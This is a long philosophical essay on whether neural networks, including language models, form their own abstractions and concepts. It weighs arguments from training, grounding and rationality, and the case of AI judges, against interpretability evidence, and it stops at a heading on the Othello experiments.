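# Do Neural Networks Form Their Own Abstractions? The Philosophical Arguments and the Evidence from Inside the Models

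## What it would mean for a network to have abstractions of its own

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some sort pictures, while the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write text and code. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems form abstractions of their own or only reproduce statistical patterns in their examples. Some philosophers argue that training on statistics can yield only correlations, so a network has no concepts or reasons. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inside of trained networks, report finding internal states that track things in the world and drive the output.

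This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what words mean. Philosophers and interpretability researchers use "concept" differently, and "own" can mean at least four things.

### How a network computes and learns

A network takes in numbers. For a picture these are the brightness values of the pixels. For text, the program first cuts the text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. The numbers then pass through a series of layers, each consisting of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a fixed function $f$, for instance one that turns any negative sum into zero:

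$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the neuron's threshold. The results go to the next layer. The *activation* of one part of the network is the list of numbers it produces while processing an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. The last layer outputs a probability for each possible label or, in a language model, for each possible next token.

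Training sets the weights. A loss function scores how far the output lies from the right answer, for example $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. An algorithm works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Then it does the same with the next example, up to billions of times. For a language model the right answer is simply the token that came next in the text. (Chatbots go through further training on sample answers and human rankings.)

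*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), for example, describes a classifier that researchers deliberately trained badly, using 20 pictures of wolves and huskies chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

That classifier used logistic regression, which amounts to a network with a single neuron, so its learning can be worked through by hand. In this example, with invented numbers, the neuron receives two measurements between 0 and 1, the paleness of the ground and the length of the muzzle. Both weights start at zero, so the neuron gives the first picture, a wolf, a 0.5 probability of being a wolf. The correct value is 1, so the error is 0.5. For this type of neuron, each weight changes by the error times its measurement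 times a step size, here 1. The wolf's measurements are 0.9 for the ground and 0.6 for the muzzle, so the weights rise to 0.45 and 0.30. The second picture is a husky on dark ground, with measurements of 0.1 and 0.5. The neuron gives it a 0.55 probability of being a wolf, but the correct value is 0, so the weights fall by about 0.05 and 0.27. After two pictures, the ground has a weight of 0.40 and the muzzle a weight of 0.03.

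Nobody specified that snow should affect the neuron's output. Someone did choose the two measurements in this small example, but in a network with many layers, the earlier layers compute measurements from the pixels, and the same procedure adjusts their weights too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

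### Abstraction, representation, concept, feature

An *abstraction* is an internal state or procedure that treats many different inputs alike because they share something that matters to the task. The wolf classifier has one, because it puts grey and brown animals, running or lying down, in the same class if the ground is pale. A biologist would reject this rule, but the definition doesn't require an abstraction to be a good one, and the rule classified all 20 training pictures correctly.

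A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses that way. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning researchers often apply the word to any intermediate activation. Philosophers' theories are stricter, and according to Millière and Buckner (2026) in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, they have converged on two conditions: the state must carry information about the thing, and that information must guide what the system does next. The state must also be capable of being wrong, which is hard to guarantee. For example, a frog might have a neural state that is usually triggered by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for fly-or-bee and is never wrong. The usual solution is to define what the state stands for by its function.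 Evolution kept the state because it helped the frog deal with flies, so the state is wrong when a bee triggers it. The same reasoning applies to a network, with training in place of evolution.

The wolf classifier is a problem for this repair because training history alone doesn't settle what its internal state represents. When it labels a husky on snow "wolf", the state may have misrepresented the animal, or it may have correctly represented the ground, which is a bad guide to the animal in this case. Training kept the state because it separated the 20 training pictures, and "wolf" and "pale ground" separated them equally well. A theory that also considers what the state responds to would favour "pale ground".

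A *concept* is an abstraction that a system can apply correctly or incorrectly and use in inference, though theories differ on what else it requires. A shepherd who recognises a wolf infers that it eats meat and that the sheep should come in. The classifier's sensitivity to pale ground leads only to a single number, which the classifier doesn't use for further inference, so it is an abstraction but not a concept. Interpretability researchers usually use a less demanding definition. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human has a word for. This is close to what the philosopher would call an abstraction. So a researcher who reports a concept inside a model and a philosopher who denies that the model has any do not necessarily contradict each other.

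A *feature* is a candidate unit of a network's representation, usually a direction in the space of its activations. An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and we can measure how far that point lies along any direction. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a "furriness" direction. The activations for different cats lie far along this direction and along a "pointy-earedness" direction, so they are close together and form a cat region.

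The word "feature" has several meanings, though. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things called features. Williams and colleagues point out a worse ambiguity. The word sometimes means the item inside the model and sometimes the property of the input that the item stands for. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. In the wolf case, the vehicle is a number, and the content is snow, or pale ground, or wolf.

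### Four questions in the word "own"

A system meets the *use* criterion if its own processing relies on a representation, and the *boundary* criterion if a distinction lies where the system draws it rather than where the researcher's label puts it. It meets the *origin* criterion if it worked an abstraction out from data rather than taking it from human descriptions, and the *acquisition* criterion if it can form further abstractions from new evidence. A system can meet some of these criteria and not others.

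A network can carry information that it hardly uses. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model that they train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. A probe on the miniature neuron's two inputs would recover muzzle length perfectly, because muzzle length is one of them, even though the neuron's output hardly depends on it.

The evidence from larger networks is less clear. When a picture combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, some vision networks classify it by texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that shape information may still be present in these networks' intermediate layers. It also warns that a cue that loses when the two conflict may still contribute to ordinary recognition. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects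 to the test pictures themselves, because the supposed texture still carried colour and bits of contour. To find out what a network uses, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

The description of the wolf classifier leaves the boundary of its category unclear. Its makers wrote that it responds to snow "(or light background at the bottom)". "Snow" is their label, and it is a guess until someone tests it. A photo of a husky on white sand would show whether the classifier responds to snow or to pale pixels.

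People do not always set the boundaries of their concepts themselves either. Someone may believe that arthritis can occur in muscles. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Tyler Burge, that person's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, because the wider community of speakers and experts fixes the reference. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, uses the case to separate what a concept refers to from how the person who has it sorts things. Communities also draw different boundaries. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, not all cultures distinguish cutting from breaking.

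Where a concept came from does not settle whether a system has it. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, observe that people get the concept of purgatory from books, stories and sermons. A believer can still worry about purgatory, pray about it and draw conclusions from it, and nobody would say that the believer lacks the concept because someone else thought of it first. The wolf classifier's labels mentioned only wolves and huskies, so its pale-ground rule came from the pictures, where its makers had planted it. That abstraction was useless, even though the classifier worked it out itself. Origin is much harder to establish for language models, because the text they learn from is already sorted by human words.

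Acquisition concerns what happens after that. A trained network normally handles new inputs with the weights that training left it. Show the wolf classifier a thousand huskies on snow and it will answer "wolf" a thousand times, unless someone resumes the training. (Language models complicate the picture, since they can pick up a pattern from the text in front of them without any change of weights.)

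The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that even people cannot acquire basic concepts by learning. He held that to learn a concept is to test a hypothesis, and that the correct hypothesis must already contain the concept. Margolis and Laurence report that few accepted his conclusion that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are innate, and Shea cites evidence that children come to grasp natural number by learning a principle about counting. The miniature neuron seems to count against Fodor's premise, since it arrived at its rule through small adjustments to two numbers and never tested a hypothesis. But Fodor could answer that the neuron was given "pale ground" as an input and didn't have to learn it. His argument is harder to defend for a network that starts from pixels.

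### Acting because of something, and representing it as the reason

Whether a network represents the reason for its own output is a further question, easily confused with these four. The *operative reason* for an output is the consideration that produced it. When the classifier calls a husky on snow a wolf, the operative reason is the pale ground, but the classifier has no state that represents the ground's role in its answer. The explanations in the 2016 experiment came from a separate method that the researchers applied to the classifier's predictions.

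People can also respond to a feature without representing it as their reason. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* describes a waiter who carries tall cylindrical cups and flat bowl-shaped ones without spilling. His hands adjust because of the shape, though he has never noticed that the coffee moves differently in the two. He can represent the shape as his reason only after someone tells him that there are two kinds of cup and he begins to watch and classify his own handling by shape. A network might therefore use an abstraction, draw its boundary, originate it and go on to form others without representing why it gives its answers. A system that does state a reason may state one that did not produce the output.

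### What philosophers ask of a concept

Four requirements for having a concept have wide support, though people disagree about how strictly to read them. A thinker must be able to recognise the same thing across different presentations, misapply the concept, draw inferences with it, and recombine it with other concepts. The wolf classifier does well on the first requirement and arguably meets the second, since it often errs by its makers' standard, but it fails the other two.

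The recombination requirement has its own literature. Gareth Evans named it the "generality constraint" in 1982. On his account, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji, and can put any other individual they have a concept of in either place. Shea calls free recombination "a widely agreed datum", but philosophers disagree about how much of it a thinker needs. *The Generality of Particular Thought* rejects the arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one. Carruthers (2012) distinguishes several versions and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that even invertebrates have concepts.

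Philosophers disagree about what else having a concept requires. Donald Davidson thought that having a belief requires grasping the difference between truth and error, and that only interpreters of language grasp it. Margolis and Laurence counter with birds that recover thousands of food caches in a season, taking into account which food will spoil and whether another bird was watching. Robert Brandom compared animal representations to thermometers, which respond reliably but make no inferences. Margolis and Laurence reply that it is unclear which inferences would be good enough. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* adopts the criterion of Newen and Bartels, who require a creature with the concept "green" to represent green as a colour. Their example is the parrot Alex, who answered "What color?" and "What shape?" differently for the same object.

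Fisher argues in *Distinctively Human* that the main reason to deny concepts to language models is that, without bodies, they cannot see, smell or pick lavender, and so cannot simulate doing so when they process the word. The strong claim that concepts require such simulation looks doubtful even for humans. Shea cites patients who have lost motor abilities but can still name pictured objects and say what they are for.

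Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is, and the answer affects how much evidence from inside a network matters. Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. If so, it makes sense to look for them inside the network. A minority take them to be abilities, such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing conclusions about cats. On that view, behaviour is the main evidence that a network has a concept, and internal evidence matters mainly for showing how far the ability extends.

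Replying to Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea suggests treating "concept" as a theoretical term with several legitimate definitions, and saying which attributes one means and what they explain. A narrow definition might require only general-purpose combination, which would include young children, some computational systems and perhaps some animals. A wide definition would also require working memory, control of attention and the ability to draw on the senses in imagination. Shea thinks the language-model chatbots of the time did not meet it. Whether a network has concepts in the narrow sense depends on how freely its internal states combine, which researchers can test.

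## The arguments that a statistical learner has no reasons of its own

Some philosophers think we can know the answer, or at least where the burden of proof lies, before anyone runs such tests. They start from familiar facts about a language model, such as what its developers trained it to do or that it has never seen a cat. From these they conclude that it understands nothing, has no concepts of ordinary things, or does not think at all. A system that doesn't think has no reasons of its own either, if a reason is a consideration that a thinker takes into account. (Its outputs still have operative reasons, as the wolf classifier's did.)

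### The argument from training

In 2020, a post on the Blog of the APA, *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, stated that deep learning systems usually have no internal model of what their data are about. Its grounds were the way training adjusts the weights, which it described as "iterative statistical curve fitting". Miracchi Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, gives a more careful version of this argument. Her subject is any system that learns to predict text from data about which words occur where. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

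1. A system understands meaning only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain, causally, how it works and what it does.
2. Sensitivity to word statistics is enough to explain what language models do.
3. An explanation that mentions only word statistics is simpler than one that adds sensitivity to meaning, and we should prefer the simpler one unless there is further evidence for the other.
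4. So, as things stand, we should conclude that language models do not understand meaning.

The first premise, which she calls the Functioning Criterion, is close to the use criterion. Her example of a system that may carry information without using it is Word2Vec, a 2013 program that learns to predict nearby words and in doing so gives each word a vector, or list of numbers. Researchers found that they could solve analogies by arithmetic on these vectors. Suppose, with invented two-number vectors, that "Switzerland" is (2, 5), "Swiss" is (2, 1) and "Cambodia" is (7, 5). Subtracting (0, 4) from "Switzerland" gives "Swiss", and subtracting it from "Cambodia" gives (7, 1). If the method works, the word closest to that point is "Cambodian". One version of Word2Vec solved 55% of the analogies about meaning in its makers' test and 59% of those about grammar.

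The vectors therefore carry information about nationality. But the researchers did the subtraction, and their result doesn't show that Word2Vec relies on nationality when it predicts a word's neighbours. People who think language models represent the world can accept this premise. Goldstein and Levinstein argue for that view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and list causal efficacy among the conditions a representation must meet.

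Miracchi Titus supports the second premise with a well-known puzzle. Linda is 31, outspoken, a former philosophy student and worried about discrimination. People tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found that Word2Vec and two similar programs reproduce this mistake, in that the vector for Linda's description lies closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". He took this as a sign that such vectors might underlie human judgement. Miracchi Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's occur more often near the word "feminist", so the program can produce this result without any grasp of what a feminist is.

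This is convincing for Word2Vec, whose workings are simple. For large language models, a lot depends on what "word statistics" covers. In a narrow sense these are counts of which words appear near which. In a broad sense they include the probability of the next token given all the text so far,

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens up to this point. Anything that predicts text well is sensitive to this probability, including a person who understands every word. So in the broad sense the premise is true, but it leaves open how the network works the probability out, and meaning might come in there. In the narrow sense the premise does exclude meaning, but then it is a factual claim about the network that could easily be false.

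Suppose that Priya puts a stapler in the blue drawer, moves everything from the blue drawer to the green one, and locks the red one, and a network is asked where the stapler is. Probably no text contains this story, so the network can't rely on counts of what followed it and needs a procedure that covers new cases. "Name the last colour" wrongly gives red. "Name the colour after *to the*" gives green by luck, and keeping track of the stapler also gives green. More stories would rule out any particular shortcut, but someone can always think of another, so Miracchi Titus is right that good answers alone don't show how a system produced them.

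Her third premise is harder to assess because it is unclear what we should count. An explanation in terms of word statistics mentions fewer kinds of property. But if it needs thousands of separate shortcuts where an explanation in terms of meaning needs only one state that tracks the stapler, the second explanation may be shorter. Goldstein and Levinstein make the related point that some internal grasp of physics would be an efficient way to predict what comes next in a physics textbook.

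Miracchi Titus doesn't claim to have shown that language models lack understanding, and she describes evidence that could change her mind. In causal abstraction analysis, researchers propose a causal model of what the network does, look for internal states that correspond to the model's variables, and test the match by intervening on those states. The best example available to her was a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, but she had two objections. First, the researchers had trained this copy of BERT on hand-labelled sentences to detect the structures they later found. Second, they had not ruled out a rival causal model whose variables were word statistics. Researchers have since intervened on networks that learned only by prediction, including one trained on moves in the board game Othello. This work answers the first objection, but the second applies to any such experiment.

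### What would have to be true inside the network

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers write down all the sensible conversations that could take place in, say, an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with the three lines so far, and so on. The machine's replies would be as good as a person's, yet Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

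Block was arguing against the view that the capacity to give sensible answers is enough for intelligence, but his machine also shows how little we can infer from a training objective. The loss depends only on the output. Suppose we take a network that keeps track of the stapler and write its output for every text it could read into an enormous table. The network and the table get the same loss on every text, though only the network tracks anything. So we can't infer from the objective that a network contains only word statistics, just as we can't infer understanding from its answers. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, draw a similar conclusion about meaning. They think meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, and that we can't determine those relations from the training data or the objective.

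A language model can't be Block's table, because the table would be too big. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, a conversation of 100 tokens could run in $10^{100}$ ways, while a network with a trillion weights has only $10^{12}$ numbers to store everything in. If the network does well on a fair sample of these conversations, it must be treating a great many of them alike, so it has abstractions by the definition used so far. These need not be interesting, since the rule "name the last colour" also treats many stories alike.

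Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three things that a network might acquire as it learns to predict: features such as the "furriness" direction, links between features that record particular facts, and compact circuits that connect many facts by one principle. A network could have a compact circuit for arithmetic but little more than stored phrases for the rules of cricket. The argument from training requires that all the states that produce the network's predictions correspond to patterns in text and none to what the text is about. The training objective gives us some reason to expect shortcuts, because training reinforces them whenever they lower the loss, but researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether it relies on them for a given task.

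### The argument from grounding

An older argument doesn't depend on what training rewards. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the speakers. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and asks for comments, and according to Bender and Koller the octopus is stuck. In Piantadosi and Hill's retelling, it could not pick out a coconut either, however well it used the word. The argument can be put like this:

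1. To have a concept of a concrete thing, a system must have some connection to things of that kind, for instance through perception or action.
2. A system trained only on text has no such connection.
3. So it has no concepts of concrete things.

The second premise holds for fewer and fewer systems. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that models such as Gemini process pictures along with text, and that some models now control robot arms, so the argument would apply at most to text-only models. On Miracchi Titus's view, pictures supply new statistics about which arrangements of pixels go with which captions, but don't close the gap between statistics and meaning. A dollar bill has square corners, but they don't look square in a photograph taken at an angle, so a model that matches images to captions is probably tracking something more complicated than the bill's shape.

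Even text-only models have a connection of sorts to the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes the states that a model forms when it processes the word "cat". Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that this route is too indirect with an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other. A drop in air pressure causes both. Any plausible theory of representation has to allow for indirect connections like this one, so it needs a reason to exclude the route through text.

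The first premise conflates the demand that the system's states be about lavender in particular with the demand that the concept give access to what lavender looks and smells like. Shea makes the second demand when he calls concepts "plug and play" devices. As Fisher explains Shea's view, a concept is a label that a thinker can combine with others in working memory, and it also gives access to what the thinker's senses, motor system and emotions have stored about the thing. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there and imagine the bees, and use this to decide without first turning any of it into sentences.

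A text-only model fails this test. But the test fits what Shea elsewhere treats as the wide definition of "concept", and a system that fails it may still have concepts in the narrow sense. Fisher adds that language models seem to have no long-term memory in which to keep knowledge about lavender, because they generate each answer afresh. I doubt this, because a model's weights stay the same between conversations, and something in them makes "purple" a likelier continuation than "orange". To find out whether the weights keep what belongs to lavender together, like a file on the subject, we would have to look inside the network.

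The demand that the states be about lavender has received two main replies. Piantadosi and Hill give the first by defending conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They would also recognise postage stamps they had never thought of before, such as one made of clear glass or a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters. Something is a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains a lot of information about such relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's path, which is possible because gravity produced the path.

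Relations alone may not settle what a concept refers to, though. Suppose someone knows only that, going clockwise, east comes after north, south after east, west after south, and north after west. All of these statements would still be true if the four names were shifted by a quarter turn. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that different sets of things can stand in the same relations, so structure has to be combined with something else. But the missing part may be small, since a single labelled compass point would fix the other three. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that text-trained models recover much of the geometry of colour space, and that a few examples linking words to real things are enough to align a model's structure with the world's. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people before modern chemistry lacked part of the concept of water.

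The other reply appeals to function. As with the frog and its flies, a network's state might represent cats because training kept it for tracking cats. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations, unlike changes to the weights, are random, but they don't think this matters, since evolution and training both set a standard for what counts as working properly.

An opponent can answer that the model is judged only on producing likely text, so the function of its states is to track text. But we don't assign functions this way in biology. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but the function of the heart is to pump blood, because that is how hearts helped animals leave more offspring. Likewise, if a state helped to predict text by tracking where things are, then tracking where things are could be its function. We would again have to examine the network to find out whether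 it has such states.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière develop the reply from function in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that prediction can select for states about the world in limited domains, and that later training on human preferences can do so more directly, since people prefer true answers. Miracchi Titus had found the evidence for this second route weak. InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, was about twice as truthful on one test as the model it came from, but nearly all of the gain came from answers like "I have no comment" where it would otherwise have been wrong. She suggests that training had merely taught it to hold back answers that the input made improbable. That is possible, but a system that holds back mostly wrong answers must have some internal sign of which answers are wrong. Nobody can tell from the test scores whether that sign is low probability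 or something closer to a check on the facts.

A related dispute is about whether the text a model produces has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if someone produces them with the right kind of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a similar view about names. A person whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to him by borrowing the name from people who know better. According to this paper, ChatGPT can't borrow names this way because it lacks even a remote intention to refer. Neither conclusion would settle whether the network has concepts. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. We may wonder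 whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them, but we don't doubt that the person has beliefs.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from what thinking itself requires. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, meaning that it mostly responds correctly to its evidence.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
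3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, because if thinking would make ChatGPT both rational and not rational, it doesn't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) explains the case for the second premise. An inference is correct here if its starting beliefs entail or confirm its conclusion. ChatGPT's starting beliefs, if it had any, would concern patterns of tokens, for example that "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is". Such beliefs don't entail or confirm a conclusion about Australia, so ChatGPT would constantly be confusing words with things. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences would be correct, but it would be thinking only about tokens.

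This takes over the disputed part of the argument from training, namely that the states inside the network concern nothing but text. If some of them track the world, the confusion disappears. And even beliefs about text can confirm beliefs about the world. A piece of evidence $e$ raises the probability of a hypothesis $h$ exactly when

$$P(e \mid h) > P(e \mid \text{not } h)$$

People write that Canberra is the capital of Australia more often if it is than if it isn't, so the pattern in the text is evidence that it is. Historians reason from documents all the time. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that a historian also believes that documents of a certain kind are fairly reliable, and that ChatGPT would need a belief, or something else, that plays the same role.

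Stoljar and Zhang intend the first premise as a claim about thinkers by and large, so it allows for ordinary human error. They argue that if a creature never once responded correctly to its evidence, it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is an extraordinarily irrational one. Gottlieb and colleagues disagree. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and that anything that makes inferences, even incorrect ones, is thinking. A teacher who finds a mistake in a student's proof, for example, still concludes that the student was reasoning. So if ChatGPT were irrational, it would still be thinking.

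The teacher's case is less extreme than the one Stoljar and Zhang have in mind, because the student gets other proofs right. On one theory that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, a mind makes an inference when a rule built into it takes it from one thought to another because of their form. The rule could be a bad one, such as going from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". A mind with only bad rules would still be making inferences, even if its steps were always wrong. If this theory is right, the extreme case doesn't support the first premise, and whether ChatGPT makes inferences depends on which rules, if any, its network contains.

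Gottlieb and colleagues propose that language models, if they think at all, think only by association, which is neither rational nor irrational. The thought of Paris may bring up the thought of France because the two have often occurred together. Reasons have no effect on such a link. If you once ate lutefisk and vomited, the smell may still make you ill even after you learn that someone had poisoned that particular fish. An association can change in two ways. In extinction, one item keeps appearing without the other, as when a bell rings but no food follows. In counterconditioning, the item comes with an opposite reward or punishment.

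This gives them a test for whether a step from one thought to another is an association. It probably is if only extinction and counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change it. They then apply the test to the ways of changing what a language model does. If a model has learned to put "furiously" after "sleep", more training on ordinary text will weaken the habit, which they classify as extinction. They classify training on human ratings, where raters mark down a reply such as "that's a stupid question", as counterconditioning. Raising the temperature setting, which makes the choice of the next token more random, affects all outputs at once, so it doesn't directly target any one step.

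The classification of training faces the same objection as the argument from training. The update rule changes weights regardless of what they do, so how training destroys a mechanism tells us only a little about what the mechanism was. If a network has learned a general procedure for adding numbers, training it on wrong sums can erase that procedure. By Gottlieb and colleagues' standard this looks like extinction, but the network has lost a method of calculation rather than a link between two ideas.

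That leaves conversation, where people do seem to give a model reasons. A model told that Baltimore isn't in Texas will stop treating Baltimore as the capital of Texas. Models also pick up rules from examples. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model will match 4 with 9, in line with $y = 2x + 1$. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they distinguish a normative reason, which counts in favour of something, from a motivating reason, which actually moves someone. Health is a normative reason to eat vegetables, but your motivating reason may be to please your parents. They argue that a motivating reason has to be something you believe, or involve a belief of yours. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which don't change during a conversation, so nothing the user types can become a belief or, therefore, a motivating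 reason.

Goldstein and Levinstein disagree. They discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that we believe something only if we can revise it in the light of strong counter-evidence, which might suggest that a model with frozen weights has no beliefs. They reply that a model's standing beliefs would be in its weights, while its occurrent beliefs would be in its activations, which change as it reads. If so, a user's correction could become a belief for the rest of the conversation. Their view seems the better one, because Gottlieb and colleagues first count both passing judgements and standing beliefs as thoughts, but consider only standing beliefs when they discuss conversation. Researchers still have to show that the activations behave like beliefs. After the correction about Baltimore, for example, they would want to find a state that affects answers about Maryland, time zones and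 driving distances, and check that altering it changes all of these answers.

### Reasons that one can be asked to defend

So far a reason has been something that moves a thinker. Philosophers in a tradition that starts with the American Wilfrid Sellars require more. In 1956 Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we both describe the person's state and place it in what he called the space of reasons, where people justify, and are able to justify, what they say. Brandom turned this into a theory of assertion, in which a person who asserts something permits others to rely on it and takes on a responsibility to defend it. A speaker who can't meet a good objection has to withdraw the claim. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things has asserted nothing, because it can't use "red" as a reason for "coloured" or withdraw it when someone objects.

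Unlike the parrot, chatbots defend their answers at length and withdraw them when users object. If taking part in this exchange is enough, chatbots might already have reasons in Brandom's sense. But a chatbot that gave way to every objection, good or bad, would be responding to contradiction rather than to reasons. One can test for this by raising sound and unsound objections to right and wrong answers. One can also check whether the chatbot gives up the other claims that rested on the one it withdrew. There is also evidence on the separate question of whether a chatbot's defence of an answer has anything to do with how it reached that answer.

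However, no experiment can establish that a model is responsible for its claims. Goldstein and Levinstein describe current AI agents as starting each session from a blank slate. Such an agent may withdraw a claim in one session and repeat it in the next. We could say that it broke a commitment, or that it was never able to make one. The choice depends partly on what we want to hold such systems, or the companies behind them, responsible for.

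Courts have to make this choice in practice. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, gives an argument against AI judges that would apply even if they never made a mistake:

1. In any legal system worth having, a ruling must rest on a rationale, which is a consideration that at least aims to justify the outcome.
2. AI systems base their outputs on correlations.
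3. A correlation does not even aim to justify an outcome.
4. So AI systems cannot give valid rulings in such a legal system.

He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would have written, using only the arrangement of words in other documents. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, it can only tell him that certain patterns of letters occur with certain frequencies in certain texts. That would be a good basis for an economic forecast, but it doesn't answer Tom's question. A human judge who explained a harsh sentence by saying "I hadn't had lunch" would also fail to answer the question, even if the explanation were true.

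The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that if AI judges write persuasive opinions, there will be little reason to prefer human judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that the monster's written opinion may justify the ruling but had no part in producing it. Anyone could write such an opinion after the ruling. In many hard cases, no outcome is right in advance, and the ruling is right partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons.

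His second premise is the argument's main factual claim, and he mostly assumes it. He limits his argument to systems that generate decisions from statistical correlations, which he takes to be inherent in current AI technology. But "correlation" may describe how training set the weights without describing what the trained network does with a case. He makes a similar distinction for people, saying that a judge weighs reasons at a higher level of description even though the judge's neurons don't. He denies that the same holds for AI because, he argues, algorithmic processes reduce to what happens in the circuits, while normative reasoning doesn't reduce to what happens in the brain. That view of the mind is contested, and it doesn't establish what a given network tracks. Suppose researchers found a state in the network that tracks whether Tom signed the contract, and changing only that state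 reversed the ruling. The ruling would then be based at least partly on the signature, which is what a lawyer would cite. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could still say that the system responds to the signature without treating it as a *reason*, and it would take more than this experiment to show that it does treat it as one.

### Which premises evidence could refute

Several of the premises are claims about what happens inside a network, even though their defenders support them mainly by pointing to training or behaviour. Findings like these would count against them:

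| Premise | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Word statistics are enough to explain what the model does. | Changing a state that tracks something in the world changes the output as predicted, and a causal model built only from word statistics fails to predict the change. |
| The model's starting beliefs, if it has any, concern only tokens. | A state that tracks a fact about the world feeds into many different conclusions that depend on that fact. |
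| The steps from one state to the next are only associations. | The form of a state determines what follows, including for combinations that never occurred together in training. |
| An AI ruling rests only on correlations. | Changing the state for a legally relevant fact changes the ruling, and changing irrelevant wording doesn't. |

None of these findings would refute a premise for all language models and all tasks. For example, the first premise might be false when a model keeps track of the stapler but true when it writes a horoscope. Failing to find a state would also only weakly support a premise, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong one.

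Evidence can only partly settle whether text-only models have any connection to concrete things. It can show whether a state tracks cats by way of text, but whether such tracking is enough depends on a theory of reference. The claim that a concept must give access to sensory information is a proposal about how to use the word "concept", and we can judge it by how much it helps explain about people, animals and machines. The claim that thinkers are mostly rational is similar, except that "rational" already contains a standard of correctness. Evidence from inside a network can show how far the network meets that standard, but not that a creature must meet it to think.

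The remaining premises are normative. One is that someone who makes a claim must be ready to defend or withdraw it, and the other is that a ruling must rest on considerations that aim to justify it. People who accept these premises can use evidence from inside a model to check whether it meets them. Volokh rejects the premise about rulings. That is a disagreement about what courts are for, and it could continue even if everyone knew what every weight in the network did.

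## When information inside a network counts as a representation: the Othello experiments

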